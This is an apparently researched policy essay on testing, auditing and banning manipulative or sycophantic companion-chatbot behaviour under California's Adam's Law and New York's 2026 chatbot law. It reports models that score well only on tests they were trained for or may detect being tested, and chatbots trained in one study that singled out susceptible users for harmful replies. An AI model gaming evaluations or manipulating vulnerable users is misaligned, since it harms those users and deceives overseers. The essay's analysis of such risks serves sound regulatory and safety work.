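### Training that improves only the test

A model can also do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, apparently because the models had learned how to behave only in that kind of story.

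Other training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

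If a company instead trains its chatbot on thousands of Reddit quarrels until it no longer takes the user's side, the chatbot may score perfectly on a test made of Reddit quarrels but still tell the man with the restaurant plan to quit his job. To interpret the score, an outsider would need to know what was in the training data, and would ideally have a second test that the developer had never seen.

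Successes like the advice experiment may also be exceptions. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His remark is more credible because his employer has an incentive to report that its training succeeds.

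### Have newer models improved?

Chatbots have improved, at least on the problems that companies have chosen to measure. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. An update later that year brought larger gains, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The table shows the share of test responses that followed OpenAI's rules.

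| Subject of the test | Before the update | After the update | Fall in rule-breaking responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations, where it had admitted its safeguards were weakest. Before the update, almost three-quarters of the responses to the psychosis prompts from the version in public use broke the company's own rules.

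OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the rules, so the doubts about awareness and narrow training apply to these scores. Other evidence also shows improvement, but less of it. The Decoder reports that external experts who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. For emotional reliance, OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in ordinary traffic, compared with 94% in the test. These measurements cover different conversations, and the experts used a different earlier model for comparison, so the figures need not agree. The improvement is probably real, but the test scores may overstate it somewhat.

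A new version of a model can be better overall but no better, or even worse, in some areas, so each version needs its own tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on child safety and mental health. In tests with several turns of conversation, it handled discussions of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse.

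## What can mandatory testing and audits still achieve?

A required test cannot prove a chatbot safe, but it may still prevent a good deal of harm. How much it prevents depends on four quantities, which multiply:

expected harm = conversations per day × days until someone fixes the fault × failure rate × average damage per failure

The number of conversations exposed to a fault is the number the chatbot holds each day multiplied by the days until the company fixes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, and an update makes it encourage a user's delusion in one conversation in 100,000. The company takes 30 days to notice and fix this, and one such failure in 50 puts somebody in hospital. Over those 30 days, the faulty version holds 300 million conversations and fails in 3,000 of them, which puts about 60 people in hospital.

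| What changes | Quantity affected | People in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60 |
| Testing before release halves the failure rate | Failure rate | 30 |
| Limits on access remove a fifth of conversations | Conversations per day | 48 |
| Complaints reveal the fault in three days | Days until the fix | 6 |
| Prompt referral to a crisis line halves the damage | Damage per failure | 30 |

Testing mainly lowers the failure rate, and how much it can do so depends on how common the fault is. A fault that occurs about once in 100,000 conversations would slip through 10,000 random test conversations about 90% of the time. But if the update failed once in 100 conversations, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, and a month of use without those tests would put 60,000 people in hospital. The most common faults take the fewest tests to find and do the most damage if missed.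 OpenAI had no test for the common fault in its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

The formula leaves out benefits. If an update would improve how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, a rule that delays it by a month also does harm.

### How California came to require assessments and audits

In September, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described Adam's Law as the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Adam's Law amends SB 243, which required a protocol for suicidal users and some disclosures, but no tests.

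A second bill from 2025, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might unintentionally keep minors from using companion chatbots at all, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. His concern was reasonable, because no test can show that a chatbot is incapable of encouraging self-harm, so a cautious operator might have offered them none. The word "foreseeably" narrowed the ban, but after so many reported failures a court might consider almost any repeat foreseeable.

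The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then tried to put the question to California's voters. OpenAI had a competing proposal, and in January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals (Common Sense Media, 2026). The merged measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required companies to publish child safety policies and undergo independent audits, with the reports sent to the state. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, objecting that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue and that it let a company write the rules for its own conduct. The two backers put the measure on hold, and legislators built on its framework instead.

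Their bill, SB 1119, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also supported the bill, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

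### The assessment before release

From July 1, 2027, a California law (Chapter 190 of 2026) requires operators that admit users under 18 to assess the risks to those users before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in the state. An update is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.

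The operator must summarise its evaluation results and describe its methods, including any public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must also take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

The law does not specify how many conversations to test, how long they should run or what failure rate is too high. It requires the results of "any evaluation" of each harm, so a very limited evaluation could comply.

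The definition of psychological harm has another gap, because it is limited to harm to "a reasonable child". The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained treated most simulated users well and singled out a susceptible few. An operator could argue that the same messages would not have harmed a reasonable child. The definition of physical harm, which would include suicide, has no such limit.

Operators must also publish a child safety policy and keep it accurate. The policy describes in general terms how they try to prevent the listed harms, check ages and comply with the law's other duties, including crisis protocols and default settings for children. Parents can read about an operator's precautions, but the law does not require the operator to publish the assessment or its test results.

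Operators that exclude minors are exempt from most of these requirements. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that they only have to check users' ages and publish a description of how they do it. No operator has to assess the risks to adults, although most of the evidence of harm from flattery comes from experiments on adults.

### Who audits, and who sees the report

The law that Newsom signed is weaker on audits than the June 2026 draft that the Assembly Committee analysed.

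| | June 2026 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | First by January 1, 2029, then every two years |
| Rules for audits | Written by the Attorney General | Professional and industry standards |
| Full report | Goes to the Attorney General | Stays with the operator, but the Attorney General can obtain it "for cause" |
| Public information | Annual report by the Attorney General | High-level summary on the operator's website |
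| Researchers | Access to anonymised, aggregated audit data | No access |

Cost may explain part of the retreat. The Senate Appropriations Committee had warned in May that the Attorney General's annual report would bring major yearly costs. A later draft of the bill contained a general duty to keep chatbots from posing an unreasonable risk of harm to minors (CalMatters, 2026), but legislators removed it before the final vote.

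An operator that launches its first companion chatbot after the 2029 deadline needs an audit before launch. Any operator needs an extra audit before a substantial change if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. That condition is a weak point, because OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update looked good, and an assessment based on them would probably not have triggered an audit.

The auditor examines whether the operator has policies and controls that meet the law's requirements, whether it follows them, and how it tested its precautions. The auditor does not have to talk to the chatbot. The operator must provide all the documents the auditor reasonably needs, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on site.

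The operator chooses and pays the auditor, within limits set by another new law. From January 1, 2029, that law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting such audits unless they have registered with the state. Registered auditors may not examine their own work, have ties to the client that would impair their judgement, or assign anyone who, within the past year, worked for the client on the matter under audit. To register, auditors must disclose their methods and credentials, but they don't have to pass an examination. Because the registry may not open until the day the first audits are due, some operators will probably hire unregistered auditors.

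Once the auditor reports, the operator has 30 business days to send the Attorney General a summary and 90 days to post one on its website. A company officer must confirm that the summary sent to the Attorney General is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The law's official digest mentions an auditor's signature under penalty of perjury, but only an alternative audit section requires it, and that section should never take effect now that AB 1405 has passed.

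Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year do not need an audit until 2032, but they must still carry out the risk assessment.

### What a useful test would contain

A test worth requiring would start from a written definition of failure. Adam's Law tells operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", and two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a given compliment qualifies. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed. De Freitas and colleagues had an easier task in their farewell study, because they looked only at replies to a goodbye and listed six tactics that counted as manipulative. A regulator could build a standard from narrow definitions like these and have graders practise on example conversations first.

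The testers would talk to the finished product, with its hidden instructions, memory and filters switched on. Some conversations would run to hundreds of messages over several simulated weeks. The simulated users would include people with delusions, suicidal thoughts or no close friends. Each would be paired with a simulated user who makes the same requests but shows no sign of being vulnerable. If the chatbot encourages the vulnerable user but cautions the other, it has learned to treat vulnerable users differently. Since simulated users differ from real ones, testers would also need some adult volunteers.

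Each group of users needs its own sample. Under the 3/n bound, showing that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with suicidal users takes 3,000 independent conversations with no failure. But if passing requires a perfect record, a company can repeat the test until its chatbot passes by chance. A chatbot with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time and a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The company should therefore have to report every attempt. The rule could also allow an occasional failure in a larger sample, since one failure in about 4,750 conversations supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

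The company would repeat the test after every update, including changes to hidden instructions. Each test would include some new conversations, kept secret beforehand so that nobody could train the chatbot on them.

The company also should not choose its own testers. An auditor who disappoints a client may lose the next contract, even if payment for the current one doesn't depend on the result. A regulator could collect a fee from every operator and assign the testers itself. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for something close to this, according to the Assembly Committee. They wanted companies to test for sycophantic and delusional replies before release, publish the results, and let outsiders run their own tests and publish the findings without the company's approval.

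California has not decided who will write detailed test standards. SB 813, another 2026 law, sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises independent organisations that assess AI systems and convenes working groups to identify safety standards, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. An earlier version would have created a commission and required the state to develop minimum standards. The software trade association BSA welcomed the removal of both provisions but argued that even a voluntary state scheme was premature. The science of these tests is young, but if nobody sets a minimum, each operator will decide for itself which tests are good enough.

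### Existing benchmarks for manipulation and dependence

Public benchmarks already do some of this testing. DarkBench, published in 2025, gives a model 660 prompts and checks its replies for six kinds of manipulation, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. INTIMA, from the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts to see whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. Spiral-Bench has a second model play a suggestible user for 20 turns, then scores how much the chatbot reinforces the user's delusions.

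Such benchmarks are cheap to run and let outsiders compare products. A bad score is useful evidence of a problem, but a good score is much weaker evidence of safety, because companies can train on public questions and even a 20-turn test is short compared with months of daily conversation. Williams and colleagues found that harmful training barely changed scores on the standard benchmarks they used, as did Zhang and colleagues.

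Dependence is especially hard to test for because it develops in the user. A benchmark can count replies that seem likely to foster it, such as claims to miss the user, but only a study that follows people over time can show whether they grow dependent. For now, the most convincing tests measure narrow behaviours in real products. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 conversations per app to find differences large enough to tell the apps apart. Flourish showed none of the behaviour they tested for in its 200 conversations, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

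### Releasing an update in stages

Some faults will appear only with real users, but a company can use a staged release to limit how many people encounter them. It gives an update to a small share of users, checks for harm and expands only if the results are acceptable. If the company behind the update that put 60 people in hospital had first released it to 1% of traffic for ten days, it would have had a million conversations to examine, including about ten failures. The expected harm would have been 0.2 hospital stays.

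A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end the release. The company might commit to withdrawing the update if reviewers confirm more than three failures in those million conversations. If reviewers recognise every failure, this rule has about a 99% chance of stopping the faulty update. It also has about a 2% chance of stopping a much safer version that fails once in a million conversations. If reviewers recognise only half the failures, the chance of stopping the faulty update falls to about 73%.

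OpenAI tried the April 2025 update on a small number of users first, but it measured whether they liked the update and had not committed to stopping the rollout if the model flattered them. A mandatory scheme for staged release would have to specify which harms to count and give the decision whether to continue to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. Adam's Law does not require staged release.

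Ten days is too short to reveal an attachment that takes months to form. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of consenting adults on the old version for six months and compare their well-being with that of people on the new one. This would show whether the update caused harm that built up slowly, without delaying the update for everyone else. But the comparison would miss any dependence that both versions fostered equally.

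### The comparison with drugs

Drug makers test in stages too. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a new drug is usually tested first in 20 to 100 people, then in up to several hundred, and then in 300 to 3,000. Even if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect one in 1,000 people. The FDA still approves a drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, and it keeps monitoring for side effects afterwards.

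Chatbot rules could borrow several features of this system. The maker has to produce the evidence, researchers state beforehand what they will measure, and someone outside the company decides whether the results are good enough. Trials also usually have a comparison group, which the MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT lacked. But a drug's composition stays the same after approval, while companies update chatbots so often that a full trial would take longer than most versions last. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical software that uses AI. A maker can include in its application a plan for future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new review.

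In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed how such rules might apply to mental health devices built on generative AI. It considered what evidence the agency should seek before and after the release of a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

FDA review depends largely on what a maker says its product is for. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression has to deal with the agency, but a company that sells one as a companion generally does not, even if depressed people confide in it. Adam's Law narrows this gap for children by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

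Drug-style approval makes more sense for chatbots that offer therapy, because their makers claim a benefit that a trial can test. Requiring it for every chatbot would be excessive, since most people use them for homework and email.

### Cost, paperwork and false assurance

The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would burden startups disproportionately, according to the Assembly Committee. Thorough testing is expensive. If a long conversation costs $10 to simulate and grade, running 3,000 of them for each of ten groups of vulnerable users costs $300,000 per update. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a firm with five employees.

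The $500 million threshold spares small firms the cost of audits, which makes some sense because a small app exposes fewer people to its faults. But an app with a hundredth of ChatGPT's conversations and 100 times its failure rate would do as much harm, if each failure is equally damaging. The threshold probably exempts most specialist companion apps, whose users may be among the most vulnerable. A fee that rises with the number of users would be fairer than an exemption. Regulators could also let small operators rely on the developer's tests of the underlying model and test only what they have added, such as a persona or memory.

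Outside testers face high costs as well. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the services free, but testers who depend on a company's generosity are not fully independent of it. Fees collected by a regulator would solve this problem too.

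California's audits will examine paperwork, so a company could follow every procedure and still release a manipulative chatbot. The paperwork still has some value. Operators must keep the documents for as long as the chatbot is available and for five years after that. If the documents include launch records, an auditor could learn how the company chose between versions. The audits would be much stronger if the auditor also had to test the chatbot.

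A company may train its chatbot to pass whatever test the law requires. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, and another test can show whether the chatbot's improvement extends beyond the required one. Neither fully solves the problem, because a model may still detect that it is being tested.

The hardest objection to answer is that tests and audits can make people trust a chatbot too much. A parent who reads "independently audited" may take it to mean "safe" and let a child talk to the chatbot unsupervised. If enough parents did so, children could encounter more failures in total, even if each conversation were less likely to fail. AB 1405 partly addresses this by generally requiring auditors to describe what they did not assess and where their evidence was incomplete. But that description goes to the operator, whose website only has to summarize the results. California could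 require operators to publish the limitations next to the results, along with the highest failure rate that the tests could not rule out.

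## Which chatbot behaviours and features could be banned?

Lawmakers can ban specific chatbot behaviours or features, rather than leave parents to judge from an audit summary whether a chatbot is good enough for their child. If the law forbids a chatbot to ask a child to keep secrets, a regulator can act on one saved conversation without proving anything about the system as a whole, which helps when nobody can prove the system safe.

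### New York's twelve categories

New York's 2026 chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, forbids operators to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve categories of these features. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate.

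| Target | What the features do |
|---|---|
| Posing as human | Suggest that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character; deceive minors about its being a machine that cannot feel |
| Simulated relationships | State or imply a personal relationship, a professional one or a position of authority; present replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
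| Flattery | Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy |
| Unprompted emotional questions | Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a message |
| Old personal information | Use health or other personal matters that the user disclosed over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| Secrecy, self-harm and sexual content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce sexually explicit material |
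| Engagement above safety | Optimise engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails |

The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Unlike SB 243, it does not require that the system be able to meet social needs, so it seems to cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which can respond on almost any topic. It exempts chatbots that operators offer solely for customer service, or for research, technical help or greater efficiency, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

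The bill's text sets a start date of January 1, 2027, which Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, also reported when Hochul signed it. The date could still change. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1, 2027, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill through chapter amendments.

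Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages a child to hide self-harm, but some of the other categories cover things that happen in any friendly conversation. The sponsor's memo partly explains why they are included. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user leaves, so that the user feels guilty and stays. De Freitas and colleagues found this tactic in their farewell study, and the New York law appears to cover it.

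The law may not cover the tactic that kept people longest, hinting at something the user would miss, because such a hint need not involve emotion, flattery or a relationship. The category on engagement may not fill this gap, since it applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The operator decides what those guardrails are, so the category covers less if the operator sets few of them.

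Other categories may cover too much. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class suggests that it is a human character, and the text has no exception for role-play that a pupil asks for. The limit on emotional questions could discourage companies from letting a chatbot check on a child in trouble. If a girl asks for help with an essay and adds that nothing matters any more, a good teacher would ask about that remark before the essay. The company's lawyers would have to decide whether the same question from a chatbot counts as a direct response to her message.

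Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York business association on an earlier version of the bill, argued that the bill would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The final law lets minors use chatbots without the listed features, but whether an operator can offer such a chatbot with confidence depends on how strictly the courts read the list.

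### How Adam's Law treats flattery, memory and notifications

Adam's Law in California contains a similar list but imposes a weaker duty. From July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviours. For memory and notifications, the law instead requires fixed default settings.

| | New York's 2026 law | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Bans any flattery or sycophancy | Requires reasonable measures against praise that is excessive for the context |
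| Claims to be human or to feel | Bans them, even for fictional characters | Requires reasonable measures against them |
| Friendship | Bans any implied personal relationship | Requires reasonable measures against simulated romance, claims of a special bond and encouraging emotional reliance |
| Personal opinions | Bans them | Does not mention them |
| Memory | Bans use of older personal information | Turns memory off by default |
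| Push notifications | Does not mention them | Turns them off by default |

The June 2026 draft of Adam's Law defined "sycophantic" as validating a user with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It banned only "excessively sycophantic" replies, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as replies "likely to have the substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy" or choices. The drafters took the second definition from California's privacy law, which uses similar words for dark patterns, interfaces that manipulate people's choices.

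Neither definition survived in the signed law. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* records amendments on August 17 and 28, and the signed text reproduced by CalMatters refers instead to "excessive praise or flattery" that is out of proportion to the context. This wording is easier to apply because a prosecutor can compare a compliment with the work it praises. Under the draft, the prosecutor would have had to show how the compliment affected engagement and the child's judgement.

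But the new wording, "praise or flattery", may not cover sycophancy that involves no praise, such as telling a boy that his friend was entirely to blame for their quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that replies of this sort made people less willing to make peace. The draft's word "validating" would have covered such replies if they served engagement.

The rules on memory and notifications changed too. The draft would have required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default and to stop notifications only at certain hours. The signed law stops the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones but doesn't require operators to delete the old ones. It also turns notifications off at all hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, the law appears to let operators provide memory by default if they add effective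 guardrails.

California also allows a chatbot to remember what it needs to keep a child safe, but New York's text has no such exception. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks an innocent-sounding question about his mother's sleeping pills. Under Adam's Law, the chatbot may use Monday's conversation to protect him. An operator that followed New York's text literally would have to ignore that conversation when handling Tuesday's question. New York's attorney general can write rules to enforce the law, and a rule adding a safety exception seems justified.

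### What counts as a breach when replies are partly random?

A ban on certain replies assumes that the operator can stop them, but an operator can usually only make them rare.

It is unclear whether New York's law makes an operator liable for every such reply, and no court has yet decided. The law forbids providing design features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, which suggests that one bad reply is enough. But "design features" could mean only things the operator built on purpose, such as a jealous-girlfriend persona, in which case an accidental compliment would probably not count.

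Under the strict reading, even an excellent operator would break the law. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day with New York minors and breached one of the categories once per million, it would commit about one violation a day. For an even chance of a year without violations, its failure rate would have to be about one in 530 million. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 1.6 billion tests without a failure to show that.

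Strict liability still has advantages. Cases are simple to prove, and the operator cannot escape liability by showing that it followed the usual procedures. Because each failure costs the operator money, it has a reason to keep reducing the failure rate. But a cautious operator may withdraw the chatbot from minors altogether, as Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064, or filter so heavily that the chatbot becomes useless.

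People can easily underestimate how many acceptable replies heavy filtering blocks. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 1% of its replies, and a filter catches 95% of the flattery but also blocks 5% of acceptable replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the filter would block 95 flattering ones and 495 acceptable ones, annoying hundreds of users. The operator would still violate a ban on flattery, because five flattering replies would get through.

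A duty to take reasonable measures, as in Adam's Law, avoids this. An operator that tests for flattery, trains against it and fixes what it finds can comply even if its chatbot occasionally gives a bad reply. But nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable or how rare failures must be. If the whole industry tests badly, an operator can argue that its poor tests were normal.

Regulators could make the duty more definite by setting a maximum failure rate. If the limit for manipulative replies to a goodbye were 1%, a regulator would need only a few dozen conversations to show that PolyBuzz, the worst app in the farewell study, was in breach. Nobody would have to argue about whether a single manipulative reply was an accident. But a rate limit would still allow some bad replies. For the worst ones, such as encouraging a child's suicide, a legislature may reasonably prefer strict liability,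 even though careful operators would sometimes have to pay.

Operators can be certain of complying with a ban only when the banned feature is outside the model. To turn off memory, an operator stops passing earlier conversations to the model. The model's replies are still probabilistic, but text it never receives cannot affect them. Push notifications are even easier to turn off. A regulator can check both with a test account. To test memory, it can tell the chatbot an invented fact in one session and ask about it in the next. To test notifications, it can wait to see whether any arrive.

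The weakness of feature bans is that they seldom target the harm itself. Flattery and the farewell hint can both sway people in a single conversation, without any memory. Turning off memory also makes chatbots less useful for some purposes, since a maths tutor is worse if it forgets which topics a pupil finds hard. Adam's Law is meant to limit this loss by letting a chatbot keep educational settings.

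Still, there are good reasons to restrict memory for children. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues singled out susceptible users, and a chatbot that stores less information about a user has fewer cues for doing this. Shi and colleagues argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment, and they propose capping it in emotionally supportive conversations for all users. Such a cap would be harder to enforce than an off switch, because software would first have to identify those conversations.

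### One poem and three replies

Flattery is the hardest item on either list to define. Suppose a 15-year-old girl shows a chatbot a poem about her dead dog and asks if it is good enough to read to her class. The poem has one striking line, about the lead still hanging by the door, and is otherwise ordinary.

The chatbot might tell her that the poem is stunning and that she is a born writer. It might say only that the line about the lead works and she should cut the last verse. Or it might say that it is sorry about her dog, that the line about the lead is moving and that the class will be lucky to hear the poem.

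Telling a grieving child that her poem shows she is a born writer is probably flattery under New York's law and excessive praise under Adam's Law. Yet plenty of kind teachers have said the same, and the context that counts in California includes her grief as well as the poem. A prosecutor would probably have lost under the June draft, because one compliment about a poem is unlikely to impair anyone's autonomy.

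The sympathetic reply might breach three categories in New York, though many parents would choose it over the curt reply, which breaches none. Being "sorry" suggests a human emotion, "moving" may be a personal opinion, and the condolences arguably go beyond what she asked.

A dictionary definition of flattery would not settle which praise a ban should cover. People often call praise flattery when it is insincere, but it is unclear what sincerity would be in a language model. A ban could instead cover undeserved praise, but a court would then have to judge the quality of whatever the chatbot praised, such as a user's poem.

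The problem gets easier with many conversations. A tester could submit the same poem in a thousand conversations, saying in half of them that the user wrote it and in the rest that a classmate did. If the chatbot calls the poem good 90% of the time when it is the user's and 50% when it is the classmate's, its assessment depends heavily on what the user hopes to hear. The tester can measure this gap without judging the poem. Some gap is only tact, so a regulator would have to decide how large a gap to allow. That is much easier than deciding whether "moving" was one compliment too many, and the test suits a limit on rates better than a ban on single replies.

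### Disclosure and break reminders

A milder rule lets the chatbot behave as before but requires the operator to warn users. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's 2025 law also requires a reminder every three hours (WSHU, 2025).

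These rules are easy to implement and check, but with three hours between reminders, someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every night may never see one. Adam's Law replaces California's rule with a periodic notice for children but sets no fixed interval. Eichen and Leong's dates also suggest a gap, because the old reminders for minors end on January 1, 2027, and the new duties begin on July 1.

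A notice that a companion chatbot is not a person can correct a false belief, but it can't do much for users who already know this and are attached anyway. According to research quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, users are "often fully aware in reflective moments" that a companion is not a person, yet still find the relationship meaningful. The Committee also cites the Minnesota attorney general, Keith Ellison, who concluded that design can convey a misleading sense of humanness despite reminders.

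In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a flattering reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect on their judgement. But in a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, cited by Shi and colleagues, an AI label made people feel less heard. If both results hold for companion chatbots, a label may take away some of the comfort they give without making their flattery less persuasive.

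The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding isolated users that a chatbot is not human may harm them. A man whose only confidant is a chatbot gains little from being told this every few hours, and a reminder may come when he is most vulnerable. The risk is plausible, but the experiments on labels do not test it, since they measured reactions to particular replies rather than the effects of months of reliance. An operator could test it by randomly assigning consenting adults to receive reminders at different intervals, then tracking their loneliness and chatbot use over several months. Until someone does, it would be prudent to keep the notice at the start of a conversation, where it can correct a real mistake, and to be more careful about interrupting people in distress.

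Other kinds of notice might be more useful. Shi and colleagues suggest telling new users that talking to a chatbot may gradually reduce their wish to confide in people, which most users probably don't know. They also suggest that the chatbot point out when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and sometimes encourage the user to tell a friend. In New York, such a remark to a minor might count as unsolicited content about the user's emotions.

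In their December 2025 letter, the 42 state attorneys general asked companies to directly notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional replies. Unlike a general warning, a notice that last month's encouragement came from a faulty update gives a user a specific reason to reconsider decisions he based on that encouragement.

### A duty of loyalty

Any list of banned behaviours will miss some, as New York's may have missed the farewell hint. A duty of loyalty would be more general. Lawyers and trustees have such a duty, and must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty for companies that hold personal data, and a legislature could extend the idea to chatbot operators.

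Such a duty would directly address conflicts of interest. An operator that secretly instructs its chatbot to praise every business plan because praise keeps people talking would breach it, even if no statute mentioned business plans. Adam's Law already has some narrow rules of this type. It bars operators from using personal information in a child's chats to target advertising, and requires them to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

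The main difficulty is deciding what loyalty requires when users want something that may be bad for them. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of the people who compared chatbots chose the affirming one. Giving them that chatbot respects their choice, but withholding it may protect their friendships. A lawyer can discuss such a conflict with the client, whereas an operator makes one choice for millions of people, including some who need encouragement and others who need to hear that their plan is a bad idea.

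A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It would forbid operators from choosing a design to make more money when they know it is likely to harm users. Courts would then look mostly at launch records and would not have to decide what a good life is. OpenAI's April 2025 update would still have been a hard case, because the company had no sycophancy test and so no test result to show that it knew of the risk. Operators could avoid a duty that depends on knowledge by not testing, so the law would also have to require testing.

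### Bans on rewarding engagement

A legislature could also act on the incentive itself. Shi and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics such as time spent, message volume and return visits. The attorneys general asked companies to keep revenue out of decisions about model safety, and to judge employees and leaders on safety outcomes as well as growth. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported SB 1119, wanted the bill to prohibit both training on children's conversations and the use of unpredictable rewards that draw children back, but the signed law's lists include neither prohibition.

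Operators can be sure they are obeying a ban on training for engagement, as they can with a feature ban. They can't guarantee that a chatbot will never flatter, but they can leave return visits out of the training reward, and an inspector can check the training software. The rule would also have to cover separate software that chooses among replies, like Chai's, and live comparisons between versions.

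Even a well-drafted ban would leave much of the sycophancy, because training for approval alone can produce it. Banning all use of human approval would remove one of the main ways developers make chatbots helpful. A company that could not look at return visits might miss real failures. A sensible rule would let companies record engagement but not use it to train a chatbot or choose between versions, at least for companion apps and for children.

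Rules on pay would be harder to make effective. A legislature could ban bonuses tied to the number of daily users, but a founder whose shares gain value as the app grows has the same incentive without a bonus. If pay were tied to safety, as the attorneys general suggested, employees who earn more when the failure rate falls would have a reason to count failures less carefully, so someone outside the company would have to count them.

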